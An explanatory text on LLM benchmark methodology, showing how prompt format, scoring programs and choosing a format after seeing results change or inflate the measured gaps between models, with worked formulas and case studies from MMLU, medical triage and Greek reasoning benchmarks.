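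The objection is weaker when many people write their own prompts, because the variation in wording is then part of how they use the model. But 200 equally weighted rewrites by GPT-3.5-Turbo are unlikely to match the mix of prompts that users write. Percentiles of the scores over such rewrites describe that set of prompts, and calling the 5th percentile a novice's experience requires evidence about what novices type.

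Reporting scores over many formats is most useful for testing a general claim. A claim that Model A is better than Model B at science questions, or that a new training method improves reasoning, covers more than one layout. If the models' ranking reverses when the answer options are labeled with digits instead of letters, the claim is too broad, whichever layout is more common. For this purpose, the formats don't have to represent anyone's usage, but the evaluator should explain why the claim ought to hold under each one.

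### Reporting a gap across formats

The basic result is a list of score gaps between the two models, one for each format, all measured on the same questions. Readers can see which formats favor which model and give more weight to the formats they care about. If the list is long, the evaluator can plot the gaps in order of size. Social scientists call this kind of plot a specification curve.

A summary should give the median gap and its spread across formats. The difference between the largest and smallest gap is easy to understand, but it can only grow as the evaluator tries more formats, so it isn't comparable between a study with 10 formats and one with 200. The number of formats has less effect on the standard deviation or the range that contains the middle 90 percent of the gaps. Each gap also needs a confidence interval, as it does with only two formats.

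Evaluators should also report how often the sign of the gap changes. Counting every reversal treats a lead of one question like a lead of 200, so it helps to set a minimum size, such as the 2 points Sclar and colleagues used. With that minimum, the llama3.3-70b and mixtral-8x7b results under likelihood scoring would correctly show no winner.

Sign counts can look more precise than they are. Of the 26 configurations, 24 are four layouts in six orders each, so the 26 are not independent experiments. In the digit layout, qwen3-14b won in all six orders, which is closer to one finding that held up under reordering than to six separate findings. Grouping the results by layout, as in the table of winners above, makes this clear. Finding that the models' order never reversed in 26 configurations also doesn't give the probability that it would hold in a new one, because the 26 were not a random sample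 of the formats an evaluator might use.

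## How choosing a format after the results inflates a gap

A list of gaps, one for each format, shows readers how much a comparison depends on the prompt. But an evaluator with this list can also publish only the result from the format in which a favored model leads by the most. The published gap will then be too large on average, even if the evaluator made no mistake in any run. A simple mathematical model shows how large the excess is and how much of it would remain if the test were repeated.

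### The size of the excess

Call the favored model A and its rival B. The gap that an evaluator measures in format f is a sum of three quantities:

D(f) = μ + u(f) + e(f)

Here μ is the average gap over all the formats the evaluator might have used. The departure u(f) is the true gap in format f minus μ, and it would remain even with unlimited questions. The sampling error e(f) arises because the evaluator tested only some of the possible questions. Departures have standard deviation t, and sampling errors have standard deviation s. Both average zero, so an evaluator who picks one format at random and reports its gap will, on average, report μ.

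With two formats, the larger gap equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them:

max(D₁, D₂) = (D₁ + D₂)/2 + |D₁ − D₂|/2

The average of the two gaps is an unbiased estimate of μ. Half the distance between them can't be negative, so reporting the larger gap always adds something. If the departures and errors are independent and normally distributed, each gap has a standard deviation of √(t² + s²), and half the distance averages 0.56 times that. For K formats the result is

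expected largest gap = μ + c √(t² + s²)

where c is the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose t is 3 points and s is 2 points. An evaluator would get an s of 2 points from 1,000 questions if, on 40 percent of them, exactly one of the two models answered correctly. The table gives the average excess in points and its two sources.

| Formats tried | c | Average excess | Part due to sampling error | Part due to the format |
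|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 5.6 |

Trying a second format adds 2 points to the gap, while going from 10 formats to 50 adds less than 3. A short search therefore produces much of the bias of a long one. It can also reverse the result. If A is 2 points worse than B on average, A will still lead in at least one of ten formats about 97 percent of the time.

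The usual confidence interval doesn't reflect this, because evaluators calculate it from the questions in one format, so it captures only s. Suppose A and B are equal on average over formats and s is 2 points. A lead is then statistically significant if it exceeds about 3.9 points. In a format drawn at random, A has about a 14 percent chance of being significantly ahead, mostly because A really is better in some formats. With ten such formats, the chance that A is significantly ahead in at least one is about 77 percent.

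Real formats aren't quite independent draws from a normal distribution. Similar formats have similar departures, so they give an evaluator less to choose from. But some formats cause much larger changes than a normal distribution would predict. If one format in ten produces answers from B that the scoring program can't read, a set of ten formats has a 65 percent chance of including at least one such format. An evaluator looking for A's largest lead will probably pick that format, so this kind of search tends to find formats that don't test B properly.

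### Testing every format on the same questions

Evaluators usually run all their formats on the same questions, which makes the sampling errors similar across formats. If the test happens to include many questions that A can answer and B can't, A's lead will be too large in every format. An error that raises or lowers all the gaps equally doesn't affect which one is largest.

Let ρ be the correlation between the sampling errors in any two formats. Only the part of the error that differs between formats affects the choice, so the formula becomes

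expected excess = c √(t² + (1 − ρ)s²)

If ρ is 0.75, the average excess in the example falls from 2.0 to 1.8 points for two formats, and from 5.5 to 4.9 for ten. If the errors were identical in all formats, the excess would still be 1.7 points for two formats and 4.6 for ten, because using the same questions does not reduce t.

An evaluator can estimate ρ by scoring each question under each format as 1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right, and 0 if both or neither were right. The correlation of these scores between two formats is an estimate of ρ. It is high when the models differ on the same questions, and in the same direction, under both formats.

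The shared error makes every gap on the list uncertain, including the average, and the confidence interval has to allow for it. But it doesn't bias the chosen gap in A's favor.

### What a rerun on new questions removes

Suppose the evaluator has picked the best of ten formats and now runs it again on new questions. The format won because the sum of its departure and its sampling error was large. The new questions bring a new sampling error, which averages zero, while the departure stays the same. For normally distributed quantities, each source's share of the excess is its share of the variance:

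share that disappears = s² / (t² + s²)

share that remains = t² / (t² + s²)

If the errors are independent, with t = 3 and s = 2, the share that disappears is 4/13, or 31 percent. Rerunning the format therefore lowers the gap by 1.7 points on average, leaving it 3.8 points above μ. Many other teams could rerun the same prompt and confirm the remaining gap, because A's extra lead in that format is real. If those teams switched to another format at random, the 3.8 points would disappear too.

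Using more questions from the start mainly reduces the part of the excess due to sampling error. With four times as many questions, s falls to 1 point and the average excess from ten formats drops from 5.5 points to 4.9. Sampling error now accounts for only 0.5 points of the excess, while the part due to the format has grown from 3.8 points to 4.4, because more precise scores make it easier to find the format that truly suits A best. With unlimited questions, the excess would be 4.6 points, all due to the format.

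Whether those points are an error depends on what the evaluator claims. "A leads B by 8 points with this prompt" can be accurate. But if the evaluator claims that A is 8 points better at science questions, the whole excess is an error, and a larger test won't reveal it.

### When only the favored model gets a search

The calculations so far assume that both models receive the same format. An evaluator who searches for a format that suits A, but not for one that suits B, adds another source of bias. If a request for step-by-step reasoning adds 6 points to either model's score and only A receives it, A's lead grows by 6 points even though the format-by-model interaction is zero.

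The next table compares four ways of using ten formats. In the middle column, the two models' scores vary independently, by an amount that keeps the gap as variable as before. In the last column, formats also raise or lower both models' scores together, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

| What the evaluator does | Excess, separate effects only | Excess, with common effects added |
|---|---|---|
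| Finds the best format for each model | 0 | 0 |
| Finds the best format for A and leaves B in an arbitrary one | 3.9 | 7.3 |
| Gives both models the one format that maximizes A's lead | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Gives A its best format and B its worst | 7.8 | 14.6 |

An equal search for both models adds nothing to the gap on average if their scores vary equally with format. If A's scores vary more than B's, an equal search favors A, though that is a fair result for someone who will tune the prompt anyway.

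If formats affect each model separately, tuning the format only for A inflates the gap less than choosing the shared format with the largest gap, but it inflates the gap more if formats mostly affect both models together. These common effects are often large. In Aali and colleagues' experiments, for instance, asking for reasoning raised average accuracy by almost 6 points.

### A medical benchmark with two very different gaps

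Published results show how much an evaluator could gain from choosing between just two formats. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell how urgently a person needs medical care. The main accuracy comparison uses 527 cases that each have one agreed answer. In the question-answer format, the prompt defines four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department immediately, and asks for a single letter. In the conversational format, the model replies freely, and GPT-4.1 labels the reply with the urgency level it communicates. Each model answered every case five times in each format, and its most frequent label counted as its answer.

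| | Question-answer format | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% | 72.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| Gap | 22.3 points | 2.7 points |

A reader who saw only the question-answer scores would believe that Opus is much better at judging urgency, and that anyone building a medical assistant should avoid Haiku. A reader who saw only the conversational scores would think that the two models are about equally good and that the smaller one will do. A gap of 2.7 points on 527 cases is statistically significant only if the models differ in correctness on fewer than about one case in ten. (The conversational figure for Opus is 71.9 percent in the main results and 72.7 in an appendix. The lower figure would make the gap 1.9 points.)

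The gap changes by 19.6 points between the two formats. Linzmayer and colleagues give a confidence interval for each model's change, and combining the two intervals as if they were independent gives a range of roughly 13 to 26 points. Sampling error can't explain a change that large. The two gaps average 12.5 points, so reporting either one alone would give a figure almost 10 points from that average.

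The kinds of errors the models made explain most of the change. In conversation, all 12 models gave advice that was too urgent less often and advice that wasn't urgent enough more often. Haiku's advice was too urgent in 28.8 percent of cases when it was asked directly, but in only 4.7 percent in conversation. Opus's advice was too urgent in only 7.7 percent of cases when it was asked directly, so it had much less to gain from giving less urgent advice. In conversation, both models' advice wasn't urgent enough in about a quarter of cases.

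Both gaps therefore measure something real. The question-answer format tests whether a model picks the right level from a list, and the conversation tests which level its advice conveys. The scoring method also differs between the two formats, so the prompt alone may not account for the 19.6 points. On a sample of 132 replies, the judge agreed with one human rater 75 percent of the time and with another 84 percent, while the two raters agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The judge seems about as consistent as a person, but a good deal of disagreement remains.

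Linzmayer and colleagues published both scores for every model, so the effect of selection can be calculated. Across the 66 pairs formed by the 12 models, the gap between two models changes by 8.9 points on average from one format to the other. An evaluator who always reported the format that favored a particular model would overstate its average lead by about 4.5 points, with only two formats to choose from. In the formula, this corresponds to a √(t² + s²) of about 8 points, more than twice the value in the invented example. The two formats differ more than most pairs of prompts, since one asks for a letter and the other for advice.

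The leading model changes with the format in 22 of the 66 pairs, although some of the leads are a fraction of a point. In one of the clearer cases, Opus leads Gemini 2.5 Flash by 14.5 points in the question-answer format and trails it by 5.3 in conversation.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

The best-known example of a lead that depended on the procedure is in *Gemini* (2023), the Google team's report on its first Gemini models. The team reported an MMLU score of 90.04 percent for Gemini Ultra, making it the first model to pass the benchmark's estimate of human-expert performance, 89.8 percent. The table compares this score with those from other procedures.

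| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gap (Ultra minus GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 83.7 | 86.4 | −2.7 |
| Most likely answer, without reasoning | 84.0 | 84.2 | −0.2 |
| 32 reasoned answers | 85.0 | about 87 | about −2 |
| 32 reasoned answers, with a fallback | 90.04 | 87.29 | 2.75 |

In the procedure with a fallback, the model answers each question 32 times with reasoning. If enough of the answers agree, the most common one counts. Otherwise the evaluator uses the answer the model gives without reasoning. The team's explanation is that reasoning can make results worse on questions where a model's answers are inconsistent. The fallback added 5 points to Ultra's score and almost nothing to GPT-4's.

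Ultra leads GPT-4 and passes the human-expert estimate only under this last procedure. It is almost 3 points ahead of GPT-4 in the headline figures but behind by about as much in the five-example figures, so which model looks better depends on which figures are reported. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the sampling margin on each gap is below 1 point, which is too small to explain the change of leader.

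The comparison was fair in some important respects. Both models received the fallback procedure, and the team used validation questions to choose the required level of agreement separately for each model. The main results table prints the five-example scores directly below the headline ones and labels the procedure used for each. Readers can't tell from these scores when or why the team settled on the procedure, so the scores aren't evidence of a motive. They do show how much a report's conclusion would have depended on which row it included, if it had included only one.

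OpenAI published the five-example score for GPT-4, which is 2.2 points higher than the score the Gemini team reports for GPT-4 answering without reasoning. If OpenAI used a different prompt or harness, that may account for part of the 2.7-point deficit. The four procedures also differ in more than prompt format, because the number of answers the model gives and the way the evaluator combines them vary too.

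In *Steering at the Frontier*, Microsoft researchers soon described new prompting strategies for GPT-4 that built on Medprompt, a method they had designed for medical questions. A modified version of Medprompt brought GPT-4 to 90.10 percent on MMLU, according to McKay in *Microsoft Shares New Prompting Techniques to Push the Boundaries of Frontier AI*, which is 0.06 points above Ultra's headline score. But GPT-4 had gone through another round of prompt development and Ultra had not, so comparing the two scores repeats the one-sided search described above. Later models have overtaken both, and the episode is useful now mainly because so many of its numbers are public.

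### How this resembles p-hacking, and how it differs

Researchers in psychology and medicine call a similar problem p-hacking. A p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, and many journals have treated a value below 0.05 as a discovery. A researcher who analyzes the same data in several ways and reports only the analysis with the lowest p-value will too often report an effect that isn't real.

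*Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025), an opinion paper, applies the comparison to language models. It describes researchers who use a model to analyze data and keep rewriting the prompt until the output supports their hypothesis. Kosch and Feger call this PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". These researchers use the model as a tool to measure something else, whereas a benchmark measures the model itself, with the prompt as part of the tool. Selecting the prompt by its result causes a bias in both cases.

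Trying several formats differs from ordinary p-hacking because each format produces new data. A researcher can apply five statistical tests to the same measurements, but an evaluator who tries five formats has the models answer again each time under different conditions, so each format is a different test. It is like an examiner who gives two candidates a written paper and an interview, which may both be good tests, and then publishes the result of whichever separates the candidates more.

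This makes the problem harder to detect. A p-hacked effect that is pure noise tends to disappear when someone repeats the study with new participants. A gap found by searching through formats persists to the extent that t is larger than s, and in the example more than two-thirds of the excess remains. A critic who repeats the test with the published prompt may therefore confirm the gap and wrongly conclude that selection did not affect it.

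An evaluator who defends the format with the largest gap as the most sensitive one may be right, since a format that reduces both models to guessing hides any difference between them. But a format can also show a large gap because it happens to suit A, because it breaks B's answers, or because of luck with the questions, so the evidence that it is sensitive has to come from something other than the gap in dispute. Gelman and Loken (2013) discuss a version of the evaluator's argument in *The garden of forking paths*. A researcher who has several reasonable measures may infer, perhaps correctly, that the one with the significant result is the least noisy, but then make the mistake of drawing conclusions from that measure only.

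One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a study reporting that the link between men's arm circumference and political attitudes depended on socioeconomic status. In the American sample, this pattern wasn't significant with the set of questions from the Danish study, but it became significant after the researchers removed two of them. The researchers considered those two unreliable because they correlated poorly with the others and might have sounded odd to Americans. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but object that the researchers made them in light of the data.

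### How a single run can still involve selection

An evaluator can sometimes say truthfully that they ran one format and reported it. Gelman and Loken explain why this isn't enough. They distinguish four procedures, which translate easily to prompt formats:

1. Only one format is possible, and the evaluator uses it.
2. Several formats are possible, and the evaluator picks one before seeing any results.
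3. The evaluator reports one format, but would have reported another if the results had been different.
4. The evaluator runs many formats and reports the one with the best result.

When critics raise the problem of multiple comparisons, researchers often think they are being accused of the fourth procedure. They answer that they performed only one analysis, and conclude that they followed the second. Gelman and Loken believe that most of them followed the third without noticing.

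Suppose an evaluator expects chat-tuned model A to beat base model B and tests both in the plain format first. If A leads, the evaluator publishes the result. Otherwise, they remember that plain text can handicap a chat-tuned model, rerun both models with a chat template and publish that result, whatever it is. Suppose also that the models are equal on average over formats, and that t and s are 3 and 2 points as before.

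Half the time, A leads in plain text, by an average of 2.9 points, and the evaluator never runs a second format. In the other half, the published gap averages zero. A's average lead over all reports is therefore about 1.4 points, compared with 2.0 for an evaluator who always ran both formats and published the larger gap. The plain-text results in which A trails would have canceled out the 2.9-point average lead, but the evaluator never publishes them.

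A report from the first group describes one format, one run and one analysis. The evaluator discarded no results, so the records would contain none. Selection still occurred, because the evaluator would have done something else after a different result, but a reader can't see that in the data.

The evaluator may not notice the bias either. Gelman and Loken point out that researchers see only one set of data, so each decision seems to follow from the theory. FORRT's glossary entry *Garden of forking paths* distinguishes deliberate practices such as p-hacking from unintended ones that can have the same effect. An evaluator who switches to a chat template after a disappointing result may believe that the first test was unfair, and may be right. The bias arises because they would not have questioned the plain format after a good result.

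Citing standard practice doesn't rule out this bias. Gelman and Loken compare two studies of how women's behavior changes over the menstrual cycle, published in the same journal in the same year. One compared days 6 to 14 with all other days, and its researchers said this was the standard definition of peak fertility in their field. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Each study found a significant result using its own choice of days. Evaluators have similar freedom when they say they used "the standard prompt" for MMLU, since widely used harnesses have formatted its questions differently.

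Gelman and Loken defend this kind of criticism, which can seem unfair because it relies on a guess about what someone would have done. They argue that a p-value already depends on data that didn't occur, so anyone who relies on one has to consider what the researchers would have done with such data. They also say the problem would matter much less if real differences were large and measurements precise, and the same is true of model comparisons. If t is 3 points, no reasonable search will turn equal models into a 20-point lead. Selection also can't have created the direction of Shapira and colleagues' native-format result, because base models also won in both shared formats. It can do the most harm to leads of a few points between similar models, which are common near the top of a leaderboard.

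### When a good reason comes after the results

Suppose two evaluators have the *AcuityBench* scores for Opus and Haiku. One wants to show that the larger model is worth using, and reports the 22-point gap from the question-answer format, explaining that this format tests medical judgment without mixing in the model's writing style. The other wants to show that the smaller model is good enough, and reports the gap of about 3 points from the conversational format, explaining that patients talk to a chatbot and don't ask it to pick a lettered option. Both reasons are good, but the two reports would give readers opposite impressions.

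A good reason for choosing a format doesn't remove the bias, because the bias comes from the choice depending on the result. The reported gap contains no excess from selection if the evaluator would have used the conversational format whatever the scores were. But if the evaluator would have found the other reason more convincing after a different result, the excess is the same as if the evaluator had no reason. The formula for the expected largest gap uses K, t and s, and has no term for how well the evaluator can justify the winning format.

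A deployment rationale changes how much of the excess is an error for a particular reader. A hospital whose patients will use exactly the tested format wants to know μ + u(f), so only the sampling error misleads it. In the ten-format example with independent errors, sampling error accounts for 1.7 of the 5.5 points of excess. For a reader who wants to know which model has better medical judgment in general, all 5.5 points are error.

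Even the hospital gets this benefit only if its rationale fits just one format. "We tested in conversation because patients use the model in conversation" fits many prompts. If all ten of the evaluator's formats were conversations, the rationale applies equally to each, so the evaluator must have used the scores to choose among them. Gelman and Loken describe the same problem in psychology, where one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones.

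Reasons of this kind are also easy to find, since an evaluator could honestly defend almost any common format. A reader who can't tell whether the reason came before the scores should ask how many other formats the evaluator could have defended equally well. If there were five, including the chosen one, and t is about 3 points and s about 2, as much as 4 points of the reported lead may come from the choice of format.

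## When a late change of format repairs a faulty measurement

An evaluator who changes the format after seeing the scores may be selecting a result or correcting a mistake. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) compares several open models with versions fine-tuned to reason in Greek. One of the original models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, averaged 20.8 percent on 1,000 Greek questions when its replies were limited to 1,536 tokens, because 670 of them hit the limit before giving an answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it averaged 77.2 percent. The best fine-tuned version, which reasoned much more briefly, averaged 76.5 percent. Under the first limit, fine-tuning would have seemed to add more than 50 points, although it added none.

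A ban on late changes would have preserved this error. Evaluators often can't tell that a format is broken until they see what it produces. But if they can repair formats after seeing the scores, they can also call any inconvenient format broken, which can inflate a score gap by several points. A better scoring program corrects the measurement if the model gave the right answer and the old program missed it. But if the format made the model answer worse, a new format is a different test, and an evaluator who switches is choosing between two results.

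An evaluator can distinguish a scoring fault from a change in the model's behavior by saving the replies and rescoring them with the revised method. If the score rises, the original scoring was at fault, since nothing else has changed. If the evaluator needs new replies, the model may also have behaved differently.

### When the scoring misreads the answer

Kirouane and Petrocheilos first used a scoring program that took the last option mentioned in a reply as the answer. A model that answered correctly and then explained why the other options were wrong could therefore be marked wrong. On one set of questions, this made a fine-tuned model look 29.8 points better than the more verbose model it was tuned from. The lead disappeared when they scored the answer line that the prompt had asked for. Their program also misread numbers in the Greek style, where 17.500 means 17,500 and 3,5 means 3.5.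 This could cause it to reject correct answers, and also to accept wrong ones because it read 3,5 as 35.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring causes much of the prompt sensitivity reported by other researchers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, which varied the instruction, the option labels and the way the prompt asked for an answer. For five of the benchmarks, they compared the standard scoring method with a judge, usually Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer. The table gives the average correlation between the models' rankings under different templates.

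| Benchmark | Customary scoring | Correlation, customary | Correlation, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Likelihood of each option | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | Likelihood of each option | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Likelihood of each option | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | Word overlap with the answer | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | Rules that recognize equivalent expressions | 0.96 | 0.96 |

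The first three rows cover the same four open models. One of them, Gemma-2, had an accuracy between 0.25 and 0.90 on the ARC-Challenge science questions under likelihood scoring, depending on the template. When the judge scored its answers, the standard deviation across templates was only 0.005.

The ARC-Challenge result is weaker evidence of misread answers than it first appears. Likelihood scoring doesn't use a written reply, so the judge had to work from newly generated text. The switch therefore changed what the models did as well as how Hua and colleagues scored it. The result shows that likelihood scoring was an unstable way to rank these four models, but not that the models had been giving right answers that went unrecognized. On NarrativeQA and MATH, the models wrote replies under both methods, so the switch was closer to a change in scoring alone. The judge made almost no difference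 on MATH, because the rules already recognized correct answers well.

### Failures that a judge can hide

Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model answering each question under all 12 templates. The annotators' majority verdicts closely matched the judge's. On ARC-Challenge, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template for 86 percent of the questions. The figure was 68 percent on MATH and 52 percent on GPQA Diamond, so changing the template changed whether the answer was right on nearly half the GPQA questions. Hua and colleagues still conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. Changes on individual questions can cancel out in an average, so the average is good enough for comparing two models' overall accuracy but not for someone who needs a dependable answer to a particular question.

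A judge can also mark a reply correct when it would fail in use. Suppose a company's software needs replies in JSON, a notation of named fields that programs can read. The software can't use a right answer in broken JSON, but a judge may still mark it correct. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, asked for replies in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX and measured correct answers and valid structure separately. OLMo 3 7B gave the right answer 64.2 percent of the time and Qwen3-8B 55.9 percent. But only 39.3 percent of OLMo's replies had a valid structure, compared with 77.6 percent of Qwen's. A score that ignores structure favors OLMo by about 8 points, while a company that needs valid replies might well prefer Qwen.

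A more lenient scoring method repairs the measurement only if the claim is about whether the model knows the answer. If the claim is about whether the model follows a required format, the stricter method was measuring the right thing.

### When the requested structure lowers performance

Lee and colleagues tested six open models and four commercial ones to see whether asking for JSON changes only the appearance of an answer. If it did, lenient scoring would give the same result with or without the request. On three reasoning benchmarks, the open models averaged 61.5 percent when they answered freely and 57.3 percent when the prompt asked for one of four structures. Blocking every token that would break the structure made far more replies valid, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 55.7 percent.

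Lee and colleagues scored MATH-500 replies in two ways, which let them separate misreading from worse performance. When a rule-based program did the scoring, asking for structure lowered scores by 10.1 points on average. The program often failed to extract correct answers from the markup, and when a model judged the replies instead, the loss was 6.6 points. Misreading therefore accounted for about a third of the apparent loss.

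A second experiment suggests that much of the remaining loss was real. The open models first answered freely, then put their answers into the required structure when given a second request. The final replies had the same structure as before, yet accuracy significantly improved in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2. A scoring program that couldn't read structured replies would have marked these down too.

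Asking for structured output affects some models much more than others. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, GPT-5.4-nano led Qwen3-8B by 2.3 points when both answered freely. When the prompt asked for JSON, GPT-5.4-nano gained 13.5 points and Qwen3-8B lost 8.3, so the lead grew to 24.1. The answers are single letters, which a program can find easily in either format, so neither gap is a corrected version of the other. Lee and colleagues think the JSON template helped GPT-5.4-nano work through the puzzles more reliably.

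Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, used 100 hard mathematics problems to look for the cause of such losses. A long, detailed prompt might lower accuracy even if it didn't ask for JSON, so Fan compared a short request for step-by-step reasoning with two detailed prompts that asked for the same analysis, one in prose and one in JSON. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
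|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The gap between Sonnet and Haiku is less than 1 point with the short prompt and 36.2 points with JSON. Most of the increase comes from a limit of 2,048 tokens, which 49 percent of Haiku's JSON replies reached. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, Haiku's accuracy rose to 84.0 percent, 4.7 points below its accuracy with the short prompt. None of GPT-4o-mini's replies reached the original limit, and raising it barely changed the model's score, so its loss has a different cause.

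The token limit also largely explains why Lee and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Fan's. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Haiku 4.5 did no worse on MATH-500 with JSON, but they allowed 8,192 tokens from the start and asked for only a few fields. In Fan's tests, Haiku did as well with a simple JSON structure as it did without one.

Fan's result for Sonnet is less secure. In a separate batch, Sonnet scored 93 percent and Haiku 55.3 percent with the detailed JSON prompt. Sonnet scored only 60 and 63 percent in two later reruns, which would cut its lead over Haiku from 38 points to between 5 and 8. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the company's service, but Sonnet's scores under the other prompts stayed stable, so that explanation needs more support.

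### Separating a repair from a selection

A late repair is easiest to defend if someone could have found the fault without knowing which model the repair would help. An evaluator can hide the models' names and the difference in their scores and still count the replies that contain no readable answer or stop at the token limit. Another warning sign is a capable model that scores no better than guessing, though a weak model may score that low because the questions are hard.

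Kirouane and Petrocheilos found one such fault when they reran a model they had already tested. Only 1.1 percent of the new replies lacked the requested answer line, compared with 24 percent before. Rescoring the old replies gave 24.1 percent, so the scoring program hadn't changed. The cause was a default setting in the harness that made the chat template switch off the model's reasoning. They discarded the affected runs, which they could have done without comparing any models with each other.

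A low count of unreadable answers doesn't always rule out scoring errors. Fan reports no parsing failures, but when the scoring program couldn't find the answer field, it used the last number in the reply. It would usually find one, even if the reply stopped in the middle of a calculation. Fan also read 81 replies to problems that a model solved with the short prompt but not with JSON. Most had missing steps, arithmetic errors or a wrong approach, which is much better evidence that the failures were real than the absence of parsing failures.

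The evaluator also has to apply the fix to every model and look equally hard for faults in every model's replies. Correcting a fault for only one model can distort the gap between models' scores, just as searching for a better prompt for only one model does. Reading some of the answers that the scoring program marked correct also helps, because a fault can raise a score as well as lower it.

Publishing the results from before and after a format change lets readers see how much of the gap between models depends on the change, and a dated note of the reason helps them judge whether it repaired a faulty measurement. Rerunning the comparison on new questions can't prove that it did, because any advantage the new format gives one model will persist. But if the gap shrinks or reverses on the new questions, the case for the change is much weaker.

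If a change of format requires new replies and the old ones show no fault of this kind, the evaluator has run a second test. The report should then include the gap from each test, and neither should replace the other.

### Natural answers in health triage

In *Nature Medicine*, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health's advice wasn't urgent enough in 51.6 percent of emergencies. They told the model to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) investigated how much these restrictions affected the result.

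Their first experiment, published in March 2026, tested five models on 17 newly written cases. Accuracy was 63.6 percent with the restrictions and 70.1 percent when the models answered patients' messages freely. The gaps between models also changed, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 falling from 15.9 points with the restrictions to 0.6 without them.

In an asthma case, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text replies, but when they had to choose a letter, they chose the emergency one in only 4, 6 and 0 of 25 attempts, respectively. Both Claude models were right every time in both formats. The program read the letters correctly, so the gap was not a scoring fault. The models chose different advice when they had to give a letter, or at least expressed it differently.

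Fraile Navarro and colleagues then tested six models on 60 cases from the original study. They also rewrote each case as a patient might describe it, with the same facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. The last column of the table covers the four cases for which the original study accepted only emergency care.

| Wording of the case | Answer | Accuracy, all cases | Not urgent enough, four emergencies |
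|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Models now scored 3.1 points lower when they answered patients' messages freely than when they used the original restricted prompt. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their earlier claim that natural interaction rescues performance. Gemini's large lead over Sonnet under the restrictions didn't recur either. The two tied at 80.8 percent with the original prompt, Gemini led by 3.7 points when both answered patients freely, and Sonnet led by 5.8 points when both gave only a letter. The new cases may not fully explain these changes, since Sonnet used extended reasoning in the second experiment but not in the first.

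In one study, researchers applied every format to all the models and published both sets of results. But the restricted replies included no unreadable answers, and the advantage of free answers reversed on new cases. Switching to free answers therefore changed the test rather than repairing a faulty measurement.

The free answers had their own scoring problem. Two judge models had to assign each reply to one of the four levels. In the four emergencies, every reply to a patient's message that they marked as not urgent enough went into the level "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Many of these replies told the patient to get seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a test result was high, but the scale had no level for such advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that, because each format produced new replies, the study can't show how much of the difference comes from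 the advice and how much from the scoring. Scoring the saved free replies again on a scale that includes same-day care would help separate the two.

### The withdrawn deficit in Greek

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 of their fine-tuned versions did worse than the starting model on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points, which suggested that learning to reason in Greek had made the models forget something. They then asked the same 300 questions with a prompt that allowed only a letter as the answer, and the fine-tuned versions did 1.7 points better than the starting model. They withdrew the claim of forgetting and concluded that the gap exists only when the models reason at length. They rejected the letter-only prompt for logic questions, where it reduced the starting model's score to 29.6 percent, below the 33 percent expected from guessing.

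Rejecting the letter-only prompt for logic questions was reasonable whichever model gained, because a format that reduces a capable model to guessing can't measure its skill at logic. The case for adopting the prompt on commonsense questions is weaker, because the main sign that the long answers were at fault was the reversal, which is the result in dispute. The prompt also stops the model from reasoning in its reply, so it changes the task as well as the scoring.

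Both figures are also small. A gain of 1.7 points on 300 questions is about five questions. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos retrained one version and changed only the random seed, its overall score moved by up to 7.7 points. The deficit in all 12 versions is weaker evidence than it seems, because they compared every version with the same starting score. If the starting model happened to score a few points above its true ability on those questions, all 12 versions would seem to have got worse.

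Some of their other results support the withdrawal. They released four fine-tuned models and compared each with its starting model using likelihood scoring, which involves no written reasoning. All four gained between 1.5 and 9.2 points on the Greek versions of two commonsense tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. These gains are evidence that training hadn't removed the models' commonsense knowledge, and they are better evidence than the results on the 300 questions.

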